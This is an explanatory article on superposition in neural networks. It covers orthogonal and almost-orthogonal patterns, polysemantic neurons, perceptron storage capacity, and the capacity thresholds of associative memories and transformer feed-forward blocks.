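# How one neuron can store several unrelated patterns, and why orthogonal patterns can be recalled separately

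## Neurons, patterns and orthogonality

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or a numerical code for a stretch of text, into another through a series of steps called layers. The output depends on the network's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts, example by example, towards values that give good answers. Nobody decides in advance which part of the network will hold which piece of knowledge, and a single neuron, the smallest unit of a layer, often responds strongly to several unrelated things.

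A network can often keep unrelated patterns separate even when they share neurons. A layer carries information in the pattern of activity across all its neurons, and two patterns can involve the same neurons without disturbing each other if they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles to each other. This bears on whether anyone can remove or change one piece of a network's knowledge by switching off a neuron.

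### What a layer computes

A layer receives a vector x, which is just an ordered list of numbers, and produces another vector:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix, a table of weights with one row per neuron. Each neuron multiplies each input by the corresponding weight in its row, adds up the products, and then adds its bias, a constant given by its entry in b. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). For example, if a neuron has weights (2, −1) and no bias, the input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 = 5, so the neuron outputs 5. The input (1, 4) gives 2 − 4 = −2, so the neuron outputs 0.

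Some networks use other nonlinear functions in place of ReLU, but they all need a nonlinear function. Without one, two layers in a row would just multiply by two matrices, which is the same as multiplying by one, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything more.

The outputs of m neurons form a vector with m entries, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls this space activation space. A *pattern* is one vector of activity, across the inputs or across the neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The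 geometry of directions explains little where this picture fails, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats the picture as a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it.

### The dot product as a measure of match

Before adding the bias and applying the ReLU, a neuron computes the dot product of its input and its weights. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries: v·w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₘwₘ. It is large when the input and the weights have large entries in the same positions, with the same signs. In that sense a neuron's weights are a template, and the dot product measures how well the input matches it. Long vectors give large dot products almost regardless of direction. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which compares only the directions and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction).

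Two vectors are *orthogonal* when their dot product is zero. For example, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Both patterns use both neurons at full strength, but the two products cancel.

That cancellation lets a later layer separate the patterns. If the first pattern is present at strength 3 and the second at strength 5, the activity is 3×(1, 1) + 5×(1, −1) = (8, −2). A neuron in the next layer with weights (½, ½) computes 4 − 1 = 3, and one with weights (½, −½) computes 4 + 1 = 5. Each set of weights is called a *readout* because it extracts one quantity from the layer's activity. Here each readout gives the exact strength of one pattern, unaffected by the other. The first neuron's activity of 8 is not enough on its own to recover either strength.

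A ReLU cannot produce the −2 in this example, because its output is never negative. When all the entries are zero or positive, products cannot cancel, so two patterns are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. The example still works if the patterns are departures from a resting level. With both neurons resting at 10, the activity is (18, 8). The weights (½, ½) now give 13, which a bias of −10 in the reading neuron reduces to 3, and the weights (½, −½) still give 5. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the problem often doesn't arise, because no ReLU acts on the running vector to which the layers add their outputs.

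### How many directions fit

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, because each one adds a new dimension. If a vector along one of these directions were a weighted sum of vectors along the others, its dot product with itself would be a weighted sum of zeros, and its length would be zero.

A space can hold far more vectors if they only have to be almost orthogonal to each other. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calls two vectors almost orthogonal when their cosine similarity is between −ε and ε, for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, the angle between them can be from about 84 to 96 degrees.

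Overlaps that small are common in a wide layer. For two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared components of the first along any m orthogonal axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. The second vector can serve as one of those axes, so the dot product of the two has a typical size of 1/√m: 0.1 for m = 100, and 0.01 for m = 10,000. Its average is zero, since positive and negative values are equally likely. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) shows more fully that √m times the dot product approaches a standard normal distribution as m grows. Roughly two pairs in three therefore overlap by less than 1/√m, and about one in twenty by more than twice that.

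To work out how many such vectors fit together, let every entry be +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. The dot product of two of these vectors is then a sum of m independent terms, each +1 or −1. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves Hoeffding's inequality, which caps the chance that such a sum reaches size t at 2·exp(−t²/2m). Dividing the sum by the vectors' lengths gives their cosine similarity, so the chance that the similarity reaches size ε is at most 2·exp(−ε²m/2). N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If N is no larger than exp(ε²m/4), the chances for all the pairs add up to less than 1, so there must be at least one collection of N vectors in which every pair's similarity is smaller than ε. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows e²⁵ vectors, about 72 billion.

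The exponential grows slowly at first, though. At m = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model, the same formula guarantees only six directions at a tolerance of 0.1, while the axes alone supply 768. Luisto finds the same problem with another standard theorem and uses simulation instead, estimating that 768 dimensions can hold somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions. The phrase "exponentially many", common in this literature, applies to very wide layers and to pairs of directions. The number of features that can be active at once before their small overlaps add up to serious interference is a separate and much lower limit.

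Vectors in a trained network are not necessarily spread out like random ones. Luisto measured the cosine similarity between input embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each word or word fragment. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the average would be zero and the typical size 0.036. The average was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, but only 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa. The high averages are weaker evidence against near-orthogonal features than they seem, because a word's embedding probably mixes many features, and two embeddings that share features will overlap even if the features themselves are orthogonal.

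### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Writers on neural networks often conflate two ideas. The first is *polysemanticity*, which means that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated features. The standard example comes from GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), a network that classifies photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) generated images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise one neuron's activity, while also pushing the images to differ from one another. For unit 55 of layer mixed4e, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that the same neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, so they rejected the idea that the neuron detects some subtle visual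 property shared by cars and cats.

Polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes. Give two features a neuron each, so that their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and then rotate both directions by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron now responds to both features. But the dot product is still zero, and rotating back restores the original code with no information lost. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to show that every neuron in a layer can be polysemantic while no two feature directions overlap at all. (Rotation is only one of several proposed causes of polysemantic neurons.)

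The axes of a ReLU layer are not arbitrary. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's activity would change what the network computes. This gives some reason to expect training to align features with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. They contrast it with word embeddings, where applying an invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model. Asking what a single neuron stands for makes sense only with a privileged basis. Even then, the features may not align with the neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the axes come from the architecture and the feature directions from training, so the two need not match.

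*Superposition* concerns the feature directions. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder (any procedure that estimates the features' strengths from the layer's activity) must recover all those strengths to within a stated tolerance. Other authors define superposition more loosely, by a count. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), for instance, defines it as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features.

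Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which two neurons represent three colours. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart and every pair has a dot product of −½. If only red is present, at strength 1, and the same three directions are used as readouts, the results are 1 for red and −½ each for green and blue. A ReLU then turns the negative values into zeros. This method recovers all three features correctly from two neurons, as long as they appear one at a time. When all three colours are present, the code can fail. A dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔) map to the same point, so no decoder can distinguish them. This is why superposition suits *sparse* features, which are active on only a small share of inputs.

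Rotating the axes can't give each of the three colours its own axis, because a rotation leaves every dot product unchanged. This is the practical difference between the two ideas. If neurons are polysemantic only because orthogonal feature directions sit at an angle to the axes, a single rotation can give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions. Some neurons must then take part in more than one feature, because every feature direction has at least one nonzero entry and there are fewer neurons than features. However, neurons can be polysemantic even when there are no more features than dimensions, as the rotated pair shows.

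### Why a neuron is a poor handle on one piece of knowledge

The first of the argument's three steps is that patterns share neurons. Olah and colleagues traced an example in the weights of InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

In the second step, later layers separate the features that share neurons. Olah and colleagues argue that a later layer can still retrieve the dog feature accurately, provided cars and dogs don't appear together. They offer this as an explanation of the weights they observed, but didn't test it by intervening on the network. The arithmetic is the same as for the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the right weights recover each pattern's strength in full from the two neurons the patterns share.

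If the network keeps pieces of knowledge separate this way, switching off a neuron is a poor way to remove one of them. For example, if someone tries to delete the first pattern from the activity (8, −2) by setting the first neuron to zero, the activity becomes (0, −2). The readout for the first pattern changes from 3 to −1, and the readout for the second unintentionally changes from 5 to 1.

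## What a single neuron can store, and what it cannot tell apart

A neuron's incoming weights form a vector of the same length as an input pattern, so one neuron can store several patterns by using their sum as its weights.

Take a layer with four inputs, and three patterns:

a = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2

b = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

c = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

Each has length 1, and all three are orthogonal to one another. To keep the arithmetic simple, the neurons in this example are linear, so they output the weighted sum with no bias or ReLU.

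Neuron 1 has the weights a + b = (1, 0, 1, 0). Its response to a is (a + b)·a = a·a + b·a = 1 + 0 = 1. Although b is part of the weights, it adds nothing to the response to a because a and b are orthogonal. In the same way, the neuron gives 1 for b and 0 for c.

Nobody has to design such sums, because common learning rules produce them. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, describes a very simple rule for recognising familiar inputs, which adds a small multiple of each input to the weights. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, does something similar. Each update to a neuron's incoming weights is the current input vector multiplied by a single number, which depends on how the neuron's output affected the error. After many updates, the weights equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of the inputs received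 along the way. (Many large networks train with variants that rescale each weight's update separately, so for them this is only approximately true.)

The patterns don't have to be exactly orthogonal. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and its weights are the sum of 50 random patterns of +1s and −1s, divided by 1,000. When a stored pattern is presented, its own share of the weights contributes 1 to the response. Each of the other 49 patterns adds an unwanted contribution of about 0.03, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so they partly cancel and total about 0.22. A new pattern produces only unwanted contributions. If any response above ½ is classed as "familiar", about one classification in eighty is wrong.

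### Where the orthogonality lies

If neuron 1 outputs 1, the input could be pattern a, pattern b, half of each added together, or a plus any amount of c. The neuron reduces four numbers to one, so any two inputs with the same dot product with its weights have the same effect on everything downstream of it.

Unequal weights let the neuron distinguish a from b only if the patterns always arrive at full strength, or nearly. With the weights 2a + b, it gives 2 for a and 1 for b, but it also gives 1 for a at half strength.

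A second neuron solves the problem. Neuron 2 has weights a − b = (0, 1, 0, 1) and gives 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c. The combined activity of the two neurons is (1, 1) for a and (1, −1) for b, which are orthogonal. An input of 3a + 5b produces the activity (8, −2), from which two readouts earlier recovered the strengths 3 and 5.

The layer preserves the right angle between a and b because its two neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. If neuron 2 were a copy of neuron 1, both patterns would give the same output, (1, 1). If neuron 2's weights were a alone, pattern a would give (1, 1) and pattern b would give (1, 0), which are only 45 degrees apart.

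Two patterns can be orthogonal as inputs to a neuron or as activity across a whole layer, but a single neuron's nonzero responses to them can't be orthogonal. Each response is one number, and the dot product of two numbers is their ordinary product, which is zero only if one of them is zero. People sometimes say that a neuron can store several patterns and recall them separately if they are orthogonal, but this is not literally true. Orthogonality in the inputs stops the b in the weights from affecting the response to a, and later neurons can read the patterns separately if the layer's responses to them are also orthogonal. Orthogonal inputs don't guarantee orthogonal activity, as neuron 1 alone shows.

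### Two features in one number

One number can still carry two features if they rarely occur together. For example, Neuron 2's output is positive for a and negative for b, so its sign shows which one occurred, as long as only one did.

Shi and colleagues work out how well such a code performs. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. In the next layer, one neuron estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and another estimates f₂ as ReLU(−h).

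| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates are right in the first three rows. In the last, the features cancel, and both neurons report an absence.

To score a reader, Shi and colleagues divide its mean squared error by the variance of the feature and subtract the result from 1. A perfect reader scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. Here the error for each feature is 1 when both are present, which happens with probability p², and 0 otherwise, so the mean squared error is p². The variance of a feature that is present with probability p is p(1 − p). The score is therefore

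1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear reader, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, does much worse. Its best estimate of f₁ is h/2 + p. The error is f₁ − h/2 − p, which simplifies to (f₁ + f₂)/2 − p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, half the variance of f₁, so the score is ½ however rare the features are. Half of the variation in h comes from f₂, and a linear reader cannot remove it. The ReLU removes it whenever f₂ occurs alone, by turning the negative h into zero.

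Researchers can look for features in a trained network with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity fitted to predict a feature. At p = 0.05, a probe fitted to h would score only ½, although the next layer can read the feature almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues warn that a low probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

The score of 0.95 is an average over all inputs, and the failures are concentrated in inputs where both features occur together. At p = 0.05 this happens in only one input in 400, but the reader misses both features every time, so it misses one in twenty of all occurrences of f₁. A better reader can't fix this, because "both" and "neither" produce the same h. Adding a second neuron can, because the activity of neurons 1 and 2 is (2, 0) when a and b are both present and (0, 0) when neither is.

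Sharing the number reduces the error only when p is small. Giving the number to f₁ alone and always guessing that f₂ is absent makes a total squared error of p. The shared code makes an error of 2p², so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the unshared code guesses the average of f₂ instead of zero, its error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below ⅓. Above ⅓, the ReLU readers also do worse than the linear ones. The directions of the two features in this code are +1 and −1, which are opposite rather than orthogonal. The code works because the features are sparse, not because of the angle between their directions.

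### Using a large offset

The sign code can store strengths as well as yes/no features, provided the strengths are never negative. A scheme from an online discussion of superposition removes that restriction. On any given input, exactly one of two quantities, X and Y, is nonzero, and it follows a standard normal distribution, so it may have either sign. The encoder chooses a large offset, such as 10, and stores Z = X + 10 when X is nonzero and Z = Y − 10 when Y is nonzero. A positive Z means that Y is zero and X is Z − 10, while a negative Z means that X is zero and Y is Z + 10. For example, Y = −0.7 is stored as −10.7. An error would require the nonzero quantity to be at least ten standard deviations from its mean, which in practice never happens.

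Decoding this doesn't take an elaborate reader. If X and Y stay between −4 and 4, two ReLU neurons are enough to recover X:

X = (4/3)·ReLU(Z − 6) − (1/3)·ReLU(Z + 6)

At Z = 12 this gives 8 − 6 = 2, the correct value, and at any Z below −6 it gives 0. The encoding is harder because the network must detect which quantity is active before it can add the right offset.

The scheme is an illustration, and its author knew of no practical network that works this way. It shows that counting the numbers in a layer is a poor measure of how much the layer can hold. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a formula. A number that ranges from −R to R and can be read in steps of δ has 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values. With a range of ±14 and steps of 0.01, that is 2,801 values. With unlimited precision, one number could hold any amount of information. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.31 and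 0.52 stores both as 0.3512. Useful capacity depends on how much of this later layers can extract with weighted sums and ReLUs, and how much noise they have to tolerate.

Some evidence suggests that language models partly separate concepts by level of activity. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) fed four models texts from known categories, such as sports and business news, and recorded each entry (which they call a neuron) of the vectors that the layers pass on. For each category, an entry's values formed roughly a bell curve. In the entries that responded most strongly, the curves for different categories had different centres and overlapped little. The curves overlapped more in less responsive entries and in early layers, and they overlapped completely in some GPT-2 entries.

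They then tested whether these ranges could be used to target one category without affecting the others. In one condition they set a large share of the entries in the second-to-last layer to zero on every input, and in the other they did so only when an entry's value fell within the target category's usual range. On a set of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, GPT-2's accuracy on the target category fell by about 80 percentage points in both conditions. Its accuracy on the other categories fell by 15 points in the first condition and by less than 2 in the second, which suggests that the ranges were fairly separate. In Llama 3.2, accuracy on the other categories fell by 91 points in the first condition and by 66 in the second, and the second drop is hard to reconcile with well-separated ranges.

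Even the GPT-2 result falls well short of the offset scheme. Each text belongs to only one category, so an entry's level shows at most which category is present. There is no sign that it encodes the separate strengths of two quantities. The centres would also differ if each entry were a sum of many features, some of them more common in sports news than in business news.

### How many yes/no labels one neuron can store

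The neurons so far output strengths, but a neuron that only has to output yes or no can handle far more patterns. A threshold neuron outputs +1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 when it is negative. Suppose it has n inputs, and each of P random patterns is labeled +1 or −1 by coin toss. The neuron can store the labels if some set of weights gives the correct output for every pattern.

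When patterns a, b and c are orthogonal, a neuron can answer yes to a and b and no to c by using the signed sum a + b − c as its weights. With n inputs, at most n patterns can be orthogonal to each other, but a threshold neuron can store more than n patterns because its weighted sums only need the right sign and don't have to equal 1 or −1.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, found the limit by counting. Let L(P, n) be the number of different labellings of P patterns that a neuron with n inputs can produce, assuming that no n of the patterns are linearly dependent. Now add one more pattern. Every labelling that was possible before extends to the new pattern in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some weights that produce the old labelling give the new pattern a sum of exactly zero, because a tiny change to those weights can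 then tip the answer to either side. Weights that give the new pattern a sum of zero are orthogonal to it, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and L(P, n − 1) of the old labellings are possible with them. Hence

L(P + 1, n) = L(P, n) + L(P, n − 1)

This rule generates Pascal's triangle, so its solution is a sum of binomial coefficients. Dividing that sum by 2ᴾ, the number of possible labellings, gives the chance that a neuron can store a random labelling. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) states the formula, which equals the chance that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than n heads.

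With P = n the chance is 1, since n − 1 tosses can't give n heads. With P = 2n it is exactly ½, by symmetry. A neuron with 100 inputs can almost always store 150 random patterns, but it can store 200 only half the time and 250 less than one time in a thousand. The drop becomes sharper, relative to n, as n grows. Cover concluded that a threshold neuron has a natural capacity of two random patterns per weight.

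The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in 1988 by a different method, which *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains. She calculated what fraction of all possible weight vectors give every pattern its right label. As the number of patterns grows, this fraction shrinks and the remaining solutions become more alike, until they converge on a single one at two patterns per weight. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) describes this as a rather simple case, in which the solutions form a convex set and good training algorithms can reach the limit.

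At full capacity, some weighted sums are barely on the right side of zero, so a small error in the input can flip the answer. A safety margin makes the neuron more robust but reduces the number of patterns it can store. If every sum has to clear zero by one standard deviation of the sums that random patterns typically produce, Gardner's formula gives a capacity of only about 0.52 patterns per weight.

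The figure of two applies to random patterns with random labels. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* presents calculations in which the capacity can fall below two when similar patterns need different labels. This is because the neuron then has to rely on the small differences between them. If similar patterns share a label, the capacity can be higher.

The labels also aren't stored in particular weights. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025) finds that when a neuron uses only some of its inputs, the limit is two random patterns per input used, for any choice of inputs. A neuron with 1,000 inputs could therefore store nearly 1,000 random labels using any 500 of its inputs, though each choice of inputs would need its own weights.

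### Why storing a label is easier than recalling a pattern

A threshold neuron at full capacity outputs +1 for about n of its 2n patterns. These patterns have nothing in common except the label, so the neuron is about as polysemantic as a neuron can be. Its output shows only which of the two groups a pattern belongs to, so someone who sees a +1 cannot tell which of the n patterns produced it, let alone reconstruct that pattern.

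A random pattern of n entries, each +1 or −1, contains n bits, while its label contains one. The neuron's 2n labels total 2n bits, enough to write out only two of the patterns in full. Tyulmankov makes a similar comparison for whole networks. With about n² weights, a network can recall on the order of n patterns, or recognise on the order of n² patterns as familiar, because recall takes about n bits per pattern and recognition about one. His example of recognition without recall is realising partway through a film that you have seen it before, but having no idea how it ends.

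A single neuron's binary output can't pick out one answer from many candidates, as is needed to match a city to its country. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) uses this example and replaces the neuron's weight vector with a matrix. The matrix outputs a vector, which a later step can compare with each candidate. The number of associations the matrix can store grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas the number of labels one neuron can store grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

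## Recalling one association from a shared weight matrix

To match cities to countries, a weight matrix has to store pairs of vectors. In each pair, the *key* is the input that should trigger the memory, such as a vector for Lyon, and the *value* is the output the matrix should then produce, such as a vector for France. All the pairs share the same weights.

Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson separately described memories of this kind in 1972. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits Kohonen with the simplest version, which builds the matrix by adding up one term per pair.

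### Storing pairs as a sum

The term for each pair is an outer product. The outer product of a value v and a key k, written vkᵀ, is a table with one row per entry of v and one column per entry of k. Each cell contains the product of the two corresponding entries. To store n pairs, the memory adds their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

The two-neuron layer from the previous section is a small memory of this kind. Its keys are a = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and b = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, and their values are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The outer product for a has two identical rows, (½, ½, ½, ½), and the one for b has the rows (½, −½, ½, −½) and (−½, ½, −½, ½). Their sum has the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which are the weights of neurons 1 and 2.

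Each of the eight weights, including the four that equal zero, is the sum of ½ from the first pair and either ½ or −½ from the second. Changing any weight therefore affects recall of both pairs. For example, setting the first weight to zero changes the first entry of the output from 1 to ½, whether the input is a or b.

To recall a value, the memory multiplies W by a key. The outer product vᵢkᵢᵀ times the key kⱼ equals (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ, so every stored pair adds its own value to the output, multiplied by the overlap between its key and the key presented. If all the keys have length 1, then kⱼ·kⱼ = 1 and

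W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ) vᵢ, summed over every i other than j

The sum is the interference from the other stored pairs. It is zero if the keys are orthogonal, so the memory returns exactly vⱼ. If the memory holds two pairs whose keys overlap by 0.1, the first key returns v₁ + 0.1v₂.

This condition doesn't restrict the angles between the values, so two orthogonal keys can even share the same value, as Lyon and Paris would. Those angles matter later, when another layer must distinguish one value from another.

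### Random keys and best-match recall

Suppose a memory holds 100 pairs whose keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Two random keys typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Presenting one key therefore returns the right value plus the 99 wrong ones, each multiplied by about 0.03 with a random sign. Because the values are nearly orthogonal, the squared lengths of these wrong contributions sum to about 99/1,000. Their total, the interference, has a length of about 0.32, almost a third of the length of the right value.

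This interference is spread over many directions, and only about 0.03 of it falls on any one wrong value. A later step can take the dot product of the output with each of the 100 stored values and choose the value with the highest score. The right value scores 1, give or take about 0.01. A wrong value typically scores within 0.05 of zero, with the difference from zero due partly to the interference and partly to a slight overlap with the right value. The highest score among the 99 wrong values is usually about 0.12, so the right value is chosen by a wide margin.

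Best-match recall still works with far more pairs than dimensions. With 10,000 pairs in the same 1,000 dimensions, the interference has a length of about 3.2, roughly three times that of the value it obscures. But a typical wrong value scores only about 0.1 above or below zero, and the highest-scoring of the 9,999 wrong values scores about 0.4, while the right value scores about 1, give or take 0.1. According to an estimate by Barnfield and colleagues, the chance that any of the 10,000 keys retrieves the wrong value is at most about one in 700.

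Choosing the keys more carefully would not help much at that load. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that applies to any choice of n keys in d dimensions: n ≤ d(1 + ε²), where ε² is the average squared interference. With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, ε² must be at least 9, and random keys already give about 10.

Recall is much worse when the keys all point in roughly the same direction. If 100 keys all overlapped by 0.27, the average Luisto measured for the word embeddings of the smallest GPT-2, each wrong value would be added with a weight of 0.27 instead of about 0.03, and the interference would have a length of about 2.7. Part of this problem is easy to fix by removing what the keys have in common. Abdulla and colleagues build their keys from sentence embeddings, which share a large common component, so they subtract the average embedding before storing anything.

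### Exact recall with overlapping keys

Overlapping keys can still give exact recall if they are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Instead of adding outer products, one then solves the equations Wkᵢ = vᵢ for the weights. If K is the matrix with the keys as its columns and V is the matrix with the values as its columns, a solution is

W = VK⁺, where K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ

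K⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of K. It replaces each key in the outer products with a corrected vector rᵢ, which has a dot product of 1 with its own key and 0 with every other key.

For example, the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, so multiplying the plain sum of outer products by k₁ gives v₁ + 0.6v₂. The corrected vectors are r₁ = (1, −0.75) and r₂ = (0, 1.25). Multiplying the matrix v₁r₁ᵀ + v₂r₂ᵀ by k₁ gives exactly v₁, and multiplying it by k₂ gives v₂.

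The corrected vectors are longer than the keys, which makes the memory more sensitive to input errors. In this example each has length 1.25, but for two keys that overlap by 0.99, each would have length about 7. Those two keys are 0.14 apart. If their values are orthogonal and have length 1, the matrix has to send the keys to points 1.41 apart, so it stretches the difference between them tenfold. An input error of 0.05 in that direction moves the output by 0.5, about a third of the way to the wrong value.

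Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) encountered this sensitivity in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* when they used a pseudoinverse to calculate how to change a small network's activity so that it would give a different answer. The full pseudoinverse added noise because it greatly amplifies any direction that the original matrix shrinks to almost nothing. Leaving out those directions gave cleaner results.

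With random keys, the sensitivity stays low until the number of pairs approaches the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the corrected vectors have a length of about 1.05 for 100 keys and about 3 for 900. Beyond 1,000 keys, the method cannot guarantee exact recall because the keys can no longer be linearly independent. Updating the memory also takes more work than with a plain sum of outer products, where adding a pair takes one new term. Here, a new key generally changes the corrected vectors of all the earlier keys.

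### Feed-forward blocks as memories

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. A feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. If neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, the block with m neurons computes

F(x) = σ(w₁·x)u₁ + σ(w₂·x)u₂ + … + σ(wₘ·x)uₘ

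This resembles the recall formula, except that each overlap passes through σ before it multiplies a vector. Ravfogel and colleagues credit Geva and colleagues (2021) with interpreting these blocks as key-value memories. They also cite Meng and colleagues (2022), whose experiments identified the middle-layer blocks as the main store of facts about named subjects and led to methods for rewriting a stored fact.

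The formula allows each neuron to store one memory, with its incoming weights as the key and its outgoing weights as the value, but a block can also store each memory across all its neurons. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) describes a block in which the incoming weights are random and every neuron helps store every key-value pair. Each neuron's outgoing weights are a sum of all the stored values, with each value multiplied by a number that depends on how well its key matches the neuron's incoming weights.

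With enough neurons, this block answers the key kⱼ with approximately

Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ)ᵖ vᵢ, summed over all i

The right key still has an overlap of 1 with itself, because 1 to any power is 1, but the other overlaps shrink. With p = 3, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001. A wider block can use a higher power and so store more pairs in the same number of dimensions. The construction proves that a feed-forward block can store facts this way, but it isn't evidence that training produces such blocks.

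### How many associations fit

The capacity of a memory depends on what counts as recall. A matrix that has to return any set of values exactly can store at most d pairs. A Hopfield network is a related design that has to reproduce the stored patterns themselves, and Giorlandino and colleagues give its limit as about 0.14d. If the memory only has to identify the right entry in a fixed list of values, the capacity is closer to d².

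Nichani and colleagues study this easier task with keys and values that are random vectors of length 1. Each key has its own value, and the memory's answer is the stored value with the highest score. They prove that a sum of outer products can recall all N pairs if d² exceeds N multiplied by some power of log N. For a feed-forward block with m neurons, the same holds with md in place of d². Both d² and md are proportional to the number of weights, so the number of pairs each memory can recall grows almost in proportion to its number of weights.

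They then trained both kinds of memory and recorded the largest N at which accuracy was at least 99%. To maintain that accuracy as N increased, d² for the matrix and md for the feed-forward block had to grow in proportion to N log N.

At most d keys can be orthogonal to each other in d dimensions. A matrix in 1,000 dimensions can therefore hold tens of thousands of pairs only if some keys overlap, which causes some interference in the output.

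The matrix's capacity also depends on each key having its own value. If there are only two possible values, v₁ and v₂, the answer depends only on which scores higher. The difference between their scores, (v₁ − v₂)ᵀWk, is a single weighted sum of the key's entries, so the whole matrix can store no more associations than one threshold neuron with d inputs, which can store about 2d random labels.

#### The exact threshold

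Two groups arrived at the exact threshold independently in May 2026. For large memories with random keys and values, it is

d² = 2n log n

where log is the natural logarithm. If d² is larger than this by any fixed percentage, there are almost certainly some weights that recall all n pairs. If it is smaller, there are almost certainly none. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the figure for a simplified problem in which each key competes against its own separate list of values. Barnfield and colleagues first conjectured it for the original problem and then proved it in a revision that August.

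A rough argument gives the formula. If the right value scores about 1, the wrong values' scores have a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. Recall begins to fail when this largest score reaches 1, which happens when d² = 2n log n.

For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,000 pairs. Barnfield and colleagues show that the plain sum of outer products requires d² to be above 8n log n, which allows only about 13,000. The limit is lower because the right scores also vary in the plain sum. Among n keys, a few will combine an unusually low right score with an unusually high wrong one, so the memory needs twice the margin. Because the size of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/d, this requires doubling d, which quadruples d².

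Better weights avoid this problem. Giorlandino and colleagues trained memories close to the limit and found that the wrong scores still followed a bell curve, but the right scores had moved to just above the usual maximum of the wrong ones. Barnfield and colleagues use a similar idea in their proof. They store all the pairs as a sum of outer products in most of the dimensions and reserve a small number of dimensions to correct the few pairs that fail or nearly fail.

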